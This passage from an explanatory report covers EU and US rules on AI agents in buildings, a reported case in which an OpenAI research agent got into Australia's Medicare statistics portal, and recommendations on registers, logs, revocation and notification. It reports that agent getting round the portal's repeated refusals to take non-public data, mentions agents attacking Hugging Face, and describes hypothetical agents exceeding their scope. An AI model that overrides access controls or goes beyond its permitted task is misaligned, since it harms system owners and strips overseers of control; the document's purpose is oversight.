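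| AI Act, duties for listed high-risk uses | Some biometric, staff-monitoring and utility-safety systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | New connected products, including software | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | AI that is a safety component of a lift, for example | 2 August 2028 |

#### The AI Act

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, postponed the two AI Act dates when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

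Most agents that adjust office ventilation would probably not count as high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introductory text gives the control of fire alarms in cloud computing centres as an example. A district heating network that supplies a whole neighbourhood could be covered, but an agent that sets the temperature on floor 6 neither runs nor protects such a network.

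A door system that checks a face against the one stored for a badge is performing verification, which the high-risk list excludes, but one that identifies people remotely from camera images can be high-risk. An agent that uses badge records to evaluate employees could also fall under the rules for employment. An owner might therefore connect an energy agent that is outside the high-risk rules and later bring it under them by using its occupancy data for a new purpose.

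Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign competent people to oversee it, follow the provider's instructions and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell workers before using it in the workplace. These are sensible practices for organisations using an ordinary ventilation agent too, even if the law does not require them.

#### The Machinery Regulation

This regulation comes closest to a legal rule against overreach. It requires that the control systems of certain self-learning machines not cause actions beyond the machine's "defined task and movement space", and that people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The provision on self-learning machines may not cover a robot that follows fixed programming, but the general safety requirements would still apply.

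The maker defines that space when it designs the product. If the cleaning robot's manual defines the space as level indoor floors, the trip to floor 8 stays within it. The robot would comply with the regulation but exceed the scope the facilities manager gave it, and the owner still has to set the limit of floors 3 to 5.

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

Manufacturers of connected products will have to protect them against unauthorised access and handle security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Door readers and other access control products are on the Act's list of important products, which face stricter checks before sale. An agent sold purely as an online service may fall outside the Act unless it is part of a connected product.

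The Act's reporting duties already apply, including to products sold before they took effect. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. But the Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has exploited it. When an agent finds the same flaw while trying to save energy, no malicious person is involved, so the duty might not apply unless the event also counts as a severe security incident.

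#### NIST's work on agent identity

In the US, NIST is working on the more basic problem of how a system can identify an agent and whoever it acts for. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and accepted comments until 2 April. The paper discusses how existing standards for logins and permissions could be used to identify agents, pass limited authority from a person to an agent and record what the agent did. It proposes a demonstration project and is not binding.

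If the law firm's agent had a proper identity, its booking request would include the agent's name, the administrator it is working for and the limits of the job. The landlord's system could then refuse agents while accepting people, or allow this agent to propose bookings but not open doors. An agent could still pretend to be a person or use a person's password, so the building should issue credentials itself rather than rely on what an agent declares.

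### The Medicare portal case

A breach involving a government website in Australia shows how long it can take for a system's owner to hear that an agent has exceeded its scope. The case is indirect evidence for buildings, but its public timeline is unusually detailed.

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it failed to get non-public data from one health institute and then, early on 19 June in Australia, turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's national health insurance system. The agent got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent and that the agent found a way around.

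The effects were limited. OpenAI reported that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. The delay caused more anger:

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, made by 12 August | Up to 55 days |
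| From that record to the email to Services Australia, the agency in charge, on 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's first look at it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to confirmation of the flaw | 5 days |
| From the email until the prime minister's office was informed | 9 days |

The first two intervals add up to the 84 days given in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. About two-thirds of that time passed before OpenAI had recorded the breach, so even a strict duty to report known incidents would have shortened only the last third. OpenAI found the breach during a review of its agents' past activity, which it began after they attacked Hugging Face. Earlier detection would have required somebody to monitor the agent while it worked or soon afterwards.

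Services Australia also lost time. OpenAI wrote to a public address for security tips that staff checked once a day, and the minister responsible acknowledged that the inbox also received hoaxes. An earlier email would have helped, as would a known contact at the agency.

At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notification in future and supported mandatory reporting. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". The person receiving a warning can often check it faster than the sender can. Services Australia could examine its own server, and a guard can walk to a door. That favours warning people before checking, although there is a reasonable argument for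 checking first, since frequent false alarms lead people to ignore warnings.

### What a building would need

Every agent should have a named person who is responsible for it. In the Medicare case, a security team found the breach and then had to work out whom to tell. In the invented office, the facilities manager could be responsible for the energy agent and the cleaning company's supervisor for the robot. Each of them needs a deputy to cover absences. The owner should refuse access to any agent without a named person responsible for it, including a tenant's agent that books lifts.

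The owner should also keep a register that people can read without opening every system. Two entries might look like this:

| | Cleaning robot | Energy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Person responsible | Cleaning company's supervisor | Facilities manager |
| Task | Clean floors 3 to 5 | Save energy on ventilation |
| Permissions | Lift to floors 3 to 5, weekdays from 8 p.m. to midnight | 60 ventilation points, weekdays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. |
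| Credential | Its own lift account | Its own account and certificate |
| Who granted the access | Owner | Owner |
| End of access | With the cleaning contract | After 12 months, unless renewed |
| Who can stop it | Guard or supervisor | Duty engineer or manager |

The register would miss gaps such as the basement door, so every few months the engineer should compare it with the actual accounts, test whether the agents can do a few things they are not supposed to do, and add what she finds. A change of tenant, contractor or model should also prompt a review.

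At a minimum, the logs should record each command, including refused ones, along with the agent's identity, the person or schedule it was working for, the equipment's response and the time. A separate record should show what the agent had read before it acted, in case somebody planted an instruction. The agent must not be able to edit either record. Calendar entries and badge data reveal a lot about people, so access to the logs should be limited, and the owner should delete the logs after a fixed period unless an investigation is under way.

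To revoke an agent's access, the engineer has to cancel its accounts, tokens and certificates, close any open sessions, and remove it from the gateway's list. She should then try a harmless command to check that it fails. The owner should also tell the operator in writing that the agent may no longer use the system. *Power Ventures* shows why this can matter in a US court, where continued access after a clear demand to stop is easier to challenge. A guard on the night shift must be able to carry out the technical steps without waiting for the written notice.

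Finally, each contract should include a duty to notify, because the statutory duties do not cover most of what tenants need to know. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers report mainly to public authorities. EU data protection law requires organisations to report many personal data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours, but a door left open may not involve personal data.

This office could reasonably require a phone call to the guard within 15 minutes of discovering any overreach that affects doors, lifts, fire equipment or fresh air. Other cases could wait until the next working day. The caller would only have to say what happened, which equipment was involved and whether the agent had stopped, and a written account could follow within a week. The owner would then inform the affected tenants. The 15-minute limit is a judgement and may be too tight for a small contractor, but a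 report of an unlocked door plainly should not sit in an inbox for 36 hours.

The duty should be mutual. If the guard sees the cleaning robot on floor 8, the robot's supervisor needs to know that night, before the robot works in another building. Once a year, somebody should call the number in the contract outside working hours to check that someone answers.
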